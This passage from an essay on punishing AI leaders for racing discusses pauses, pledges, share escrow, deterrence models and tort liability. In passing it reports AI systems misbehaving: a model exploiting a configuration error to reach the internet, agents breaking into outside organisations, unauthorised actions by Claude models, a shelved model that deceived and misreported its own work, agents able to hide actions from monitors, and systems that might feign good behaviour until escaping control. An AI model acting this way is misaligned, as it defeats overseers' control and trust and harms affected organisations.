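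Losing office can still be a heavier penalty than it looks. Many founders of AI companies believe they are working on the most important technology in history, and having to watch somebody else do that work would hurt them more than a fine that would ruin an ordinary person. The penalty is also limited, because people who lose office can still do other work. Carrington could serve at NATO without anyone supposing that the Falklands no longer mattered, and a former chief executive could advise a government or teach.

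Dismissal is much easier for the public to understand than the refusal of an honour, provided the board says which decision it is for. It falls short mainly on the requirement that others set the penalty. A board can dismiss a hired executive, and shareholders can sometimes force it to act, but a founder who controls the votes, or whose staff would follow him out, leaves only if he chooses to. His resignation is then closer to penance than to punishment.

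## Can AI leaders punish themselves?

Walzer's views on penance seem to conflict. He distrusts Weber's hero for deciding his own penance, yet he admires Camus's assassins, whose execution he calls a kind of self-punishment.

Camus's play suggests a difference between Kaliayev and Weber's hero. Both are willing to suffer for what they did, but only Kaliayev lets other people decide his punishment and carry it out. After he kills a grand duke with a bomb, the widow visits him in prison and offers to ask for his pardon. He begs her not to. That refusal is the only part of the penalty he controls, because others choose the sentence, the date and the method.

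Walzer does not seem to mind much who does the punishing, since Kaliayev's judges serve the despotism that Kaliayev is attacking. So an AI executive whom no court is pursuing might be able to meet Walzer's demand by giving someone else the power to penalise him. The penalty would still be a punishment even though he had agreed to it, just as striking off a doctor is a punishment even though she agreed to her profession's disciplinary rules when she joined. AI leaders have given up a good deal in 2026, but hardly any of it involved giving someone else this power.

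### The restaurant that poisoned its customers

Suppose a restaurant makes some of its customers ill. The owner closes for a week to clean the kitchen, pays the customers' medical bills, gives money to a children's hospital and pays a fine. Each of these might cost her $5,000.

Closing the kitchen is a precaution, which prevents more illness and should end when the kitchen is clean. Paying the medical bills is reparation, so the money goes to the people she made ill and the amount depends on what they lost. The gift to the hospital is a donation, since she picks the recipient and the sum and could have given the same if nobody had fallen ill. Only the fine is a penalty, because it alone condemns her for what she did.

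She might well talk about the hospital when journalists ask about the poisoning. She would be describing a real sacrifice without answering the question.

### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI slowed its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones.

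In another pause, OpenAI stopped training on 20 September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

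Anthropic also paused some work after disclosing in July that its models had taken unauthorised actions in three incidents. It stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability and, for several weeks, paused the riskier environments in which it trains them. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that some of these environments were still closed when Anthropic described the pauses, pending manual review or better monitoring tools. The company told reporters it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which models run. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria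 before finishing.

These were all precautions rather than punishments. One test is whether a pause would have ended sooner if the repairs had gone faster. OpenAI would presumably have restarted after five days if the repairs had taken only five, and nobody would have accused it of avoiding punishment. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring needs extra computing power equal to about a fifth of what it monitors. But precautions can be expensive too, just as a restaurant loses a lot of money while its kitchen is closed.

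OpenAI also acted properly, but did not punish itself, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks its users had authorised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

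OpenAI held back a stronger model while its rivals carried on, so it cannot easily claim later that competition makes a release necessary. It could reply that it was able to withstand this delay but might not withstand another. That may be true, but it would then have to explain how the two cases differ.

A company could try to turn a pause into a penalty by staying closed for a month after finishing the repairs. A leader who sincerely makes the necessity claim has good reason to refuse, since the extra month might help the careless rival he fears, and the public would then bear part of his penalty. The penalty should fall on him, and the company should set its pace on safety grounds. Treating precautions as penalties also carries some danger, because executives will be slower to pause if people take every pause as an admission of guilt.

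### Giving the money away

Anthropic's seven founders have promised the largest sacrifice of any AI leaders. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company, which listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. The pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The company's share prospectus describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom, and they can't sell most of their shares for up to a year.

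A founder might keep a promise he could legally break. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thinks the sense of peril around AI should make its new donors move faster than earlier ones.

Even if the founders give every share they promised, the pledge will be mainly a donation. Amodei explained it in a January 2026 essay. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) summarises his view that people whom AI makes rich have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, and his fear of a concentration of wealth "that will break society". That is close to the language of reparation, since some of the money might go to workers who lose their jobs. But he presents the pledge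 as an answer to inequality. He does not say that he wronged anyone by building AI quickly, and the pledge would make just as much sense if AI carried no risk of catastrophe.

The money also comes in shares, so the gift grows in value as the company does. Anthropic has put 846.8 million of its own shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2 per cent for each 50 per cent rise in value above a set baseline. This binds the company more than the pledge binds its founders, because the company has already transferred the shares. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it had announced no timetable for payouts. Both arrangements give people at Anthropic a charitable reason to win the race, and a founder who thinks each extra billion will save lives may feel less guilty about hurrying than one who only wants to get rich.

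Altman's case looks like the reverse, because he took almost nothing. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI, and his reported salary is about $76,000 a year. His co-founder Greg Brockman has a stake that was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in the year, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. But Altman turned down equity when OpenAI was setting up its ownership structure, so he can't have been accepting punishment for anything he did later. He also regrets that decision. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reports that he told *Vanity Fair* that going without equity had been a "trust-destroying thing", because most people don't think about the world that way. He repeated the regret at a conference later in the autumn. It would be odd to call his lack of equity a penalty when he chose it for other reasons and now wishes he hadn't.

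His complaint about trust resembles Walzer's suspicion of the suffering servant. People who can't see why a man gives something up wonder what he is getting instead. When the interviewer asked Altman whether he did the job for power, he answered that this "would be closer to true", and said that he wanted interesting work with a large impact. A leader who forgoes shares gives up neither power nor glory. But forgoing them makes Altman a little easier to believe when he pleads necessity, because he gains less than Brockman if the company's value rises.

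### Debts to people who came to no harm

Reparation suits some of the harm well. The duty to make reparations, which Walzer took from Nozick, must be owed to someone, and OpenAI has a list of possible claimants. The Straits Times reports that since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Telling them was a necessary first step, but it doesn't compensate them. Each organisation could add up what it spent on investigating and repairing its systems, and OpenAI could pay without a court order.

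The people whom racing puts at risk of a catastrophe are harder to compensate. They have no loss to show unless it happens, and then there may be nobody left to pay them.

People whom an AI company endangers could have a complaint even if they are never harmed. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger, and the gun doesn't fire. The neighbour is unhurt, but the man has plainly wronged him. An AI company is in a better position than this man, because it has a serious purpose and the people it endangers may benefit. But if the company wrongs people by endangering them, it has wronged them even if they escape harm.

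One might price the risk as American regulators do, who commonly value a measure that saves one life on average at roughly $13 million. Suppose a rushed decision adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to 8,000 expected deaths, priced at about $104 billion, or $13 per person alive. This is nearly all of what Anthropic's seven founders have pledged, and people who warn about AI usually have a far larger chance in mind. The calculation is crude, because it applies an American price to the whole world and treats the end of humanity as merely a large number of deaths. Still, it shows that no founder could afford to repay people in cash for a risk as large as the one he himself describes.

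Cash also seems to be the wrong thing to offer. If the man with the revolver pushed $13 under his neighbour's door, he would only add an insult. The neighbour would want him to explain what happened, apologise, and hand over the gun. For an AI company, this would mean telling the public plainly about the risks it has taken and giving outsiders some real power over the next decision. A company could also make amends by protecting people from dangers it did not create, for instance by helping hospitals defend their computers. Spending on the safety of its own models doesn't count, since it owed people that anyway.

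Anthropic has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. Both might help people whom AI endangers. But Anthropic chose the recipients and the amounts, and a debtor doesn't normally get to decide which creditors to pay or whether the payment was enough.

De Wijze argued in his 2018 essay that citizens, as well as leaders, owe restitution. Most citizens never asked anyone to race to build AI, and they would be paying restitution to themselves. But governments that urged companies on could use public money to help compensate the organisations that AI agents have broken into, without reducing what the companies owe.

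### Shares in escrow

A leader who wanted to impose a real penalty on himself would have to say what he did wrong, fix the amount in advance, hand the property to an outside trustee and leave himself no way to get it back. The last three steps would remove the control over his own punishment that makes Weber's hero hard to trust.

Enough of Anthropic's figures are public to illustrate how this might work, although Amodei has not proposed anything like it. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that he held about 240.6 million shares before the listing. The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November.

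| Dario Amodei's shares | Number | Value at $87.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole holding | 240.6 million | $21.1 billion |
| Pledged to philanthropy (80%) | 192.5 million | $16.9 billion |
| Left for him (20%) | 48.1 million | $4.2 billion |
| Half of what is left, placed in escrow | 24.1 million | $2.1 billion |

The escrow has to come out of the 20 per cent he plans to keep. If he used pledged shares, a breach would cost him only money he had already said he would give away.

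He would transfer the shares to an irrevocable trust with an independent trustee. The founders' agreement not to sell for up to a year might need an exception, or the trust could start when that period ends. The trust document would specify the wrong, for instance training or releasing a model that falls short of the standard Anthropic recommends to every developer. It would quote that standard as of the day he signed, because a company can rewrite its policies, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

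An outside evaluator, whom neither he nor the company could dismiss, would then certify whether a breach had occurred. The weak point is the evaluator's access. In 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that agents inside OpenAI could have hidden hundreds of their actions from its monitoring. OpenAI later told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Even an honest evaluator knows only what the company lets it see, so the document should treat a refusal of access as a breach.

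If Amodei reported and explained the breach within 30 days, the trustee might take only a quarter of the shares, worth about $527 million. If the evaluator found it first, the trustee would take all of them. If five years passed without a breach, he would get the shares back, since otherwise the trust would be another donation.

The trustee would enforce the forfeiture without asking whether the breach was necessary. Even if a careless rival was about to win and Amodei made everyone safer by releasing a model early, he would lose the shares, and the rest of us could thank him. This is Walzer's combination of honour and punishment, and nobody would have to settle what the rival would have done. American stock exchanges already require listed companies to take back bonuses that executives received on financial results the company later had to correct, whoever was at fault. But an executive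 who returns such a bonus is only giving back money he hadn't earned, whereas Amodei would lose shares that were his.

What happens to the forfeited shares also matters. If the company cancelled them, every remaining share, including his, would be worth slightly more. Giving them to his own foundation would be no better. The trustee should pay any identifiable victims first and give the rest to a body he has no influence over.

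The advantage of fixing the penalty in shares rather than dollars is that a breach costs him more as the race makes him richer. But the share price moves a lot. Between the end of its first day of trading and 23 November, Anthropic's stock fell from $97.17 to $87.64, which would have taken about $229 million off the value of the escrow in two trading days. The price might fall further on news of the breach, just when the trustee was collecting. A minimum penalty in dollars would deal with that.

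Even forfeiting $2.1 billion would not reduce Amodei's power. A company that the founders control holds a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Sataua reports that a founder has a say in how that company votes as long as he keeps 2 per cent of the ordinary shares he held at the listing, which for Amodei is about 4.8 million. After giving away his 80 per cent and losing the whole escrow, he would still have five times that many. A heavier penalty could also make him give up his place in that company. The separate trust that can appoint most of Anthropic's directors limits the founders' control, but it doesn't penalise anyone.

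### What the publicity is worth

The obvious objection is that the escrow would be very good publicity. Newspapers would report it the day he signed, and he would enjoy a reputation for integrity for years before he lost any shares, if he ever did. He might also tie the escrow to a wrong he was unlikely to commit.

The reply has some force. On the same figures, if the announcement made investors trust Anthropic more and raised its share price by 10 per cent, Amodei's shares outside the escrow would gain about $1.9 billion, nearly enough to cover the forfeit. But he would keep that whole gain only if he broke his pledge. If he gave away the 80 per cent, the shares he had left outside the escrow would gain about $211 million, a tenth of what he stands to lose. The escrow would therefore be much more convincing if he also made the charitable pledge binding.

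Walzer wanted leaders to be honoured for the good they do, so praise itself is acceptable, but it would be a mistake to praise a leader for a penalty he hasn't paid. People could reasonably say that signing such a document was decent, and save the rest of their admiration until the trustee had collected. A leader could avoid the suspicion by doing penance in secret, but then the public would learn nothing about the wrong, and we would again have only his word for how much he had suffered.

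The more serious worry is that the leader will choose an easy target, which he can avoid by letting other people choose. The evaluator, or a panel that included people from outside the industry, could draft the list of breaches and set the number of shares, while the leader decided only whether to sign. The same method would work for a past decision he now thinks was wrong. He would describe it to the panel, ask them to name a sum, and bind himself to pay it before he knew what it was. He would then be in roughly Kaliayev's position, though with much less at stake.

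None of the AI leaders has described such a decision. Amodei may think he has nothing to confess, and it would be dishonest to invent a crime in order to be punished for it. But he could sign the escrow without admitting past guilt. He would only have to accept that it would be wrong for Anthropic to fall short of the standard it recommends to everyone else, and he can hardly deny that while Anthropic still recommends that standard.

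## Would the prospect of a penalty stop unnecessary racing?

The prospect of a penalty can affect a leader's decision before he does anything wrong. Walzer writes that politicians commit "crimes that they only think ought to be committed", and he wants the moral stakes to be high so that they will not do so "too quickly or too often". An AI executive is in a similar position, since he can't be certain that a worse actor would win if he slowed down. If he will lose something he values by racing, he has a reason to make sure first that racing is necessary.

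As Walzer describes Hare's view, guilt makes people cautious about breaking rules, and a good man breaks one only when disaster is imminent and almost certain. Few AI leaders could say this of the disaster they fear from a rival, who may be years away from building anything catastrophic. But guilt slows down only the people who would feel it. A penalty might slow down the others too, but it would need to do so without stopping a leader who is right to race.

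### Two leaders and one penalty

A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose a leader races whenever M + G exceeds F, where M is the net moral value he sees in racing, G is his private gain (including power and reputation as well as money), and F is the penalty he expects. A sincere leader thinks racing does more good than harm (M = 30) and would also profit from it (G = 50). An opportunist would profit just as much but thinks racing does more harm than good (M = −20).

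| Penalty (F) | Sincere leader (M + G = 80) | Opportunist (M + G = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Races | Races |
| 50 | Races | Stops |
| 90 | Stops | Stops |

A penalty between 30 and 80 stops only the opportunist, and a penalty above 80 also stops the sincere leader. Walzer's penalty has to be heavy enough to make a leader hesitate, but in this model it can be too heavy, because stopping the sincere leader makes everyone less safe if he is right about his rivals.

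When the penalty equals the gain (F = G), the leader makes nothing from racing, so he races only if he thinks it right (M > 0). A single fine for everyone would work badly because leaders' gains differ. If a sincere leader has M = 30 and G = 10, and an opportunist has M = −20 and G = 100, a fine of 50 would stop the sincere leader, whose M + G is 40, but not the opportunist, whose M + G is 80. If each had to give up his own gain, only the sincere leader would race. Escrowed shares come close to this, because their value rises with the company's. But nobody can put a price on the power and interest of the job, which only loss of office would take away.

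A penalty also affects the rivals. The sincere leader's M is high because he thinks less careful companies are racing. If every company faces a penalty of 50 and the opportunists stop, his M might fall from 30 to −10, and then he would stop too. If he alone faces the penalty, his rivals carry on and his M stays at 30. An American law would fall between these two cases, because it would bind his American competitors but not the Chinese developers he may fear more.

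### What a leader believes

In this model, whether a penalty stops a leader depends on his conviction, not on whether he is right. Suppose another leader also has an M of 30, but only because he badly overrates the danger from his rivals. If he knew the facts, his M would be −20. Any penalty F that stops him will also stop the sincere leader, and vice versa, because both believe the same thing.

But a penalty can give them both a reason to find out. With no penalty and a gain of 50, a leader will race unless he discovers that M is below −50. Almost nothing he could learn about Chinese chips or a competitor's safety work would change his decision, so he has little reason to commission an honest study of either. If the penalty is 50, any evidence that lowers his estimate of M below zero will change it. This may be the best interpretation of Walzer's remark that we don't want leaders to break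 rules "too quickly". A leader must still judge whether racing is necessary, but the penalty makes him worse off if he judges wrongly.

The prospect of a penalty may also make a leader more honest with himself. People easily come to believe what makes them rich, and a leader who expects to give up his profits has less motive to exaggerate the threat from his rivals. But he would have to expect this from the start. If a legislature introduces the penalty after he has spent years publicly defending his company's strategy, it will probably come too late to change his mind.

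### The candid pay first

So far every leader has faced the same penalty for the same act, but in practice a leader who admits what he did is much easier to punish than one who denies it. Suppose the penalty is 90. The sincere leader would announce his decision and be punished for certain, while the opportunist would deny everything and get away with it three times out of four. The opportunist expects to lose only 22.5, less than his 30, so he races. The sincere leader expects to lose 90, more than his 80, so he stops. The penalty stops the wrong leader, and changing its size would not help, because at those odds any penalty heavy enough to stop the opportunist would also stop the sincere leader. To stop only the opportunist, the authorities would have to catch him more than three times in eight.

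In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, a 2013 review of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of being caught deters people than that severe sentences do. He was writing mostly about people with much less money and legal advice than a chief executive, but executives also have good reason to discount a severe penalty that they will probably never face.

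A penalty may also gradually change who holds these jobs. Public censure hurts a leader who wants to be good more than one who doesn't care. If enough scrupulous leaders leave or never apply, the companies will be run by people who see nothing wrong in racing. A badly designed penalty could therefore drive out people with the scruples that Walzer valued in his candidate. Such a penalty would do less harm if racing is unnecessary, because then we want the sincere leader to stop too.

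One way to protect candid leaders is to punish them less. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity to the first company that reports a price-fixing cartel it belongs to. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller applied a model to 20 years of American cartel cases and estimated that leniency cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59 per cent and raised the rate at which they were detected by 62 per cent. The cases only include cartels that were discovered, so the estimate depends on his model of the hidden ones. Walzer could not accept full immunity, because it would remove the punishment, but a much lighter penalty for a prompt confession would keep some of it.

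A penalty can also weaken a leader's sense that he is doing wrong. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres where some parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a small fine. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have decided that they were buying extra time. Chief executives are in a different position from these parents, but an opportunist might reason in the same way. If he thought that paying settled the matter, his M might rise from −20 to 0, and stopping him would then take a penalty of 50 instead of 30.

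### Bankers, accountants and factory owners

Evidence from other industries is mixed. The clearest comes from nineteenth-century American banking. New England states passed laws that protected a married woman's property from her husband's creditors, so a banker who married after such a law had less to lose if his bank failed than one who married before it. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks run by the two groups between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law borrowed more heavily, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were greatest where the law had reduced a banker's liability the most.

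This is good evidence for putting a leader's own wealth at stake, because the bankers differed in their exposure to loss for a reason that had little to do with how they ran their banks. But a bad loan usually fails within a few years, and courts and creditors survive a bank's failure and can collect what the banker owes. The bankers also lost money without anyone having to decide whether they had done wrong, so the study shows the effect of exposure to loss more than that of condemnation.

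Executives may respond to personal liability by changing how they misbehave. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) studied American companies' accounts before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made chief executives certify them. Companies had been manipulating their accounting estimates more and more until the act, and did so less afterwards. But they then made more use of tactics the act did not punish, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts just to reach a profit target. The study could not compare them with similar companies outside the law, and the Enron scandal alone would have made accountants more careful. Still, the switch is a bad sign for AI, because an executive could stop doing whatever the law names and race in some other way.

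South Korea has run the most direct test. Under its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, an executive who neglects safety duties can be imprisoned for at least a year or fined up to 1 billion won if a worker dies. At first the act covered enterprises with at least 50 employees and construction projects worth more than 5 billion won (about $4 million). Park, Woo and Lee, in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, compared enterprises the act covered with those it did not, using accident figures for 2017 to 2023. They found no statistically significant nationwide fall in injuries or deaths due to the act. Occupational disease did fall significantly in construction (a coefficient of −0.067), but many such diseases take years to develop, so safer work may not be the reason.

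Deaths at work fell in 2023, from 644 to 598, but Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the government was reluctant to credit the act. Much of the fall came in small workplaces that the act did not yet cover.

The act may have had little effect because few executives went to prison. According to Asia Business Daily, courts had convicted the defendants in 29 of the first 31 cases by early 2025, but only two of those cases ended in prison sentences and most of the others in suspended ones. None of the 31 involved a company with 1,000 or more employees. An earlier report, *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss*, described companies producing paperwork to protect their chief executives and quoted a complaint that everyone was looking for loopholes instead of preventing accidents. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation, the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act*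 defines the responsible officer as whoever represents and generally supervises the business, or a person with a corresponding role in charge of safety. That gives a company a reason to appoint a safety chief who can take the blame.

Two years is a short test, and Korea's courts may become stricter. But a chief executive of a large company watching these cases would have learned that conviction was likely for smaller firms and prison was unlikely for anyone. AI companies are also large, well advised and good at writing documents, so their executives could draw the same lesson.

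### Nobody left to pay

An AI catastrophe creates a problem that didn't arise under any of these laws. If a model kills a million people, its developer will go bankrupt long before it has paid for the harm, and if it kills everyone, there will be no court. So the expected penalty is close to zero when the wrong is greatest. A leader who doesn't believe in the danger won't be deterred either, since he expects never to be punished.

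In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines a system with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50 per cent chance of making its company $100 billion. He considers this a bad bet for the world but a good one for the company. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he adds that once damages exceed a company's total assets, it no longer has a financial reason to avoid increasing them.

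Frontier AI companies can pay more in damages than they once could. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether they could pay about $20 billion, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. Judging by its share price, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion in late November 2026 and could probably have raised $20 billion. But a disaster that led to such a claim would cut the company's value, perhaps enormously, by the time the victims sued.

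### Charging for near misses

Weil's solution is to make companies pay for disasters that nearly happened. Courts now reserve punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation for the victim's harm, mainly for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also award them whenever a smaller harm shows that an AI system could easily have caused one too large for anyone to pay for. In his example, a system running a clinical trial for a risky drug tricks people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The company would pay for their injuries and also for the chance that a system that deceives people this readily might have done something far worse.

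The calculation multiplies the size of each possible disaster by its probability. In the interview, Weil supposed that a system had one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths and one in a million of ending humanity. With eight billion people alive, that is 100 and 8,000 expected deaths. At the regulators' $13 million per life, the company would owe about $105 billion. A court would spread this over all the near misses it expected the system to cause, so if it expected ten, the company would owe about $10.5 billion for each. Weil doesn't think the companies need ever pay, because expecting such bills should make them work hard enough on safety to avoid them.

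Weil would also hold developers strictly liable, as the law already does with people who use dynamite or keep tigers, so that they pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. This matters for racing because courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. If Weil ran someone over, a court would ask whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he should have been driving such a big car. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but it probably wouldn't ask whether the company should have built the model at all.

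OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face looks like the sort of case Weil had in mind. Suppose a court decided that OpenAI, when it ran the test, should have seen a one-in-1,000 chance of the kind of disaster Amodei fears, with $300 billion in damage. OpenAI would owe $300 million on top of compensation, 300 times the largest fine for a violation of California's SB 53. American constitutional law would probably prevent such an award. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be much more than nine times the compensation, so if Hugging Face had lost $5 million, it could hope for about $45 million in punitive damages.

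Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) makes this objection and several others. Weil's use of punitive damages would be unprecedented, might be unconstitutional, and would require changes throughout the law of civil wrongs. Courts might not find smaller harms that reliably accompany the risk of a catastrophe. And the damages would give companies a noisy signal about what they should do differently. Trout would prefer the government to insure companies against the worst disasters and charge each one a premium based on its risk.

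Weil accepts that juries' estimates would be rough, but he thinks this is tolerable as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low. That seems right for risks where the estimates can be checked against many cases. It is much less convincing for human extinction, because juries could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in the same direction every time and nobody could show it.

Weil takes the shortage of near misses more seriously. If there are 1,000 of them for each disaster, he says, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times larger than the most a company can insure against, but if there are only ten, the damages probably can't deter the worst risks. As he understands it, insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, so 1,000 near misses would cover a $10 trillion disaster. At $13 million a life, eight billion deaths come to about $104,000 trillion, which would require some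 ten million near misses for every extinction. Weil wants developers to be as careful as if they owned the world, and his scheme can't get close to that if insurance sets the limit. Walzer only wants leaders to hesitate, and $10 billion might be enough for that.

Near misses were not rare in 2026, judging by how many organisations OpenAI had to warn about its agents. But the most dangerous system may produce the fewest near misses. Weil points out that a system that better understood its situation might behave well until it could escape human control. Companies may also learn to prevent the small harms that lead to lawsuits without making a disaster any less likely. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and proposes awarding the extra damages only where the cheapest way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. That is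 the right test, but experts would disagree in every case about whether it had been met.

The leader himself would lose little. Amodei held about 1.4 per cent of Anthropic's shares at its listing, so if a $10 billion award lowered the company's value by the same amount, he would lose about $142 million of a holding worth $21.1 billion. The award also wouldn't condemn him, since under Weil's scheme even a careful company pays. It would put a price on taking risks, which in the model would lower his G slightly.

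### Insurers who have never seen the risk

Weil proposes compulsory insurance to deal with leaders who don't believe in the danger. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not take the risk of extinction seriously, but an insurer would still want to know what it was covering before it agreed. By the time of a February talk, Weil's plan required more insurance from companies whose AI systems had more dangerous abilities (Harvard College, 2026). Insurance partly makes up for the model's failure to consider whether a leader's beliefs are true, because an insurer doesn't share his conviction and has no interest in whether he beats a rival. But the insurer can check only his beliefs about the danger from his own system, since it has no reason to study the danger from his competitors.

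Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can do even this. They look at insurance against hacking, where insurers lacked good records of past attacks and failed to foresee a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. They could not tell which customers were well protected and set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers also brought in lawyers early to keep information about an attack out of court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to help companies limit their liability in the same way, without making their systems much safer.

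This is the most damaging criticism of Weil's scheme, and Korea's paperwork gives it some support. Insurers might do better with AI if states collect the incident reports their laws now require. But there are no records of the kind of disaster the penalty is supposed to prevent, because it has never happened.

Other objections concern the form liability should take. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that the usual case for strict liability omits the cost of insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) would make developers strictly liable but cap what they owe, as the United States does for nuclear power, arguing that bankruptcy caps it anyway. Weil replies that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing a catastrophe. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should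 mainly fill gaps until regulators take over, whereas Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives lawsuits the leading role. He may be right that companies know more than regulators about how to build safe systems, but that argument is weaker when companies are racing, because they may know what would be safer and still not take the time to do it.

### Punishing the risk itself

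Under drink-driving laws, a driver over the limit commits an offence even if he gets home safely, and the police can prove it with a breath test. Weil doubts that AI has a comparable test. A carbon tax, which he used to campaign for, works because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage. Two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a tax on size would charge careful and careless companies alike. If officials could measure the danger before release, he adds, they could simply decide whether to allow the release.

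This is a good argument against taxing models by size. It has less force against penalties for offences that can be proved without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. An inspector can establish whether a company released a model before finishing the tests it had promised, refused to let evaluators in, or fell short of the standard it recommends to everyone else. A leader could commit any of these without believing in the danger, and could not escape the penalty by refusing to admit wrongdoing.

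Better detection would also allow a lighter penalty. If inspectors with proper access caught nine breaches in ten, a penalty of 34 would deter the opportunist, and the sincere leader could still race under any penalty below 80. But an opportunist will pay to hide breaches from inspectors if hiding them costs him less than the penalty.

Penalties would still not deter a company from pushing its rivals to hurry by lawful means. Weil notes that when a developer publishes information that helps others catch up, the leading companies may rush out careless products, but nobody harmed by those products could plausibly sue the developer who published the information. A company could likewise meet every standard, release a stronger model every few months and force its rivals to hurry, without committing any offence. Penalties for breaches can make that company more careful about its own models, but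 they give it no reason to slow down.
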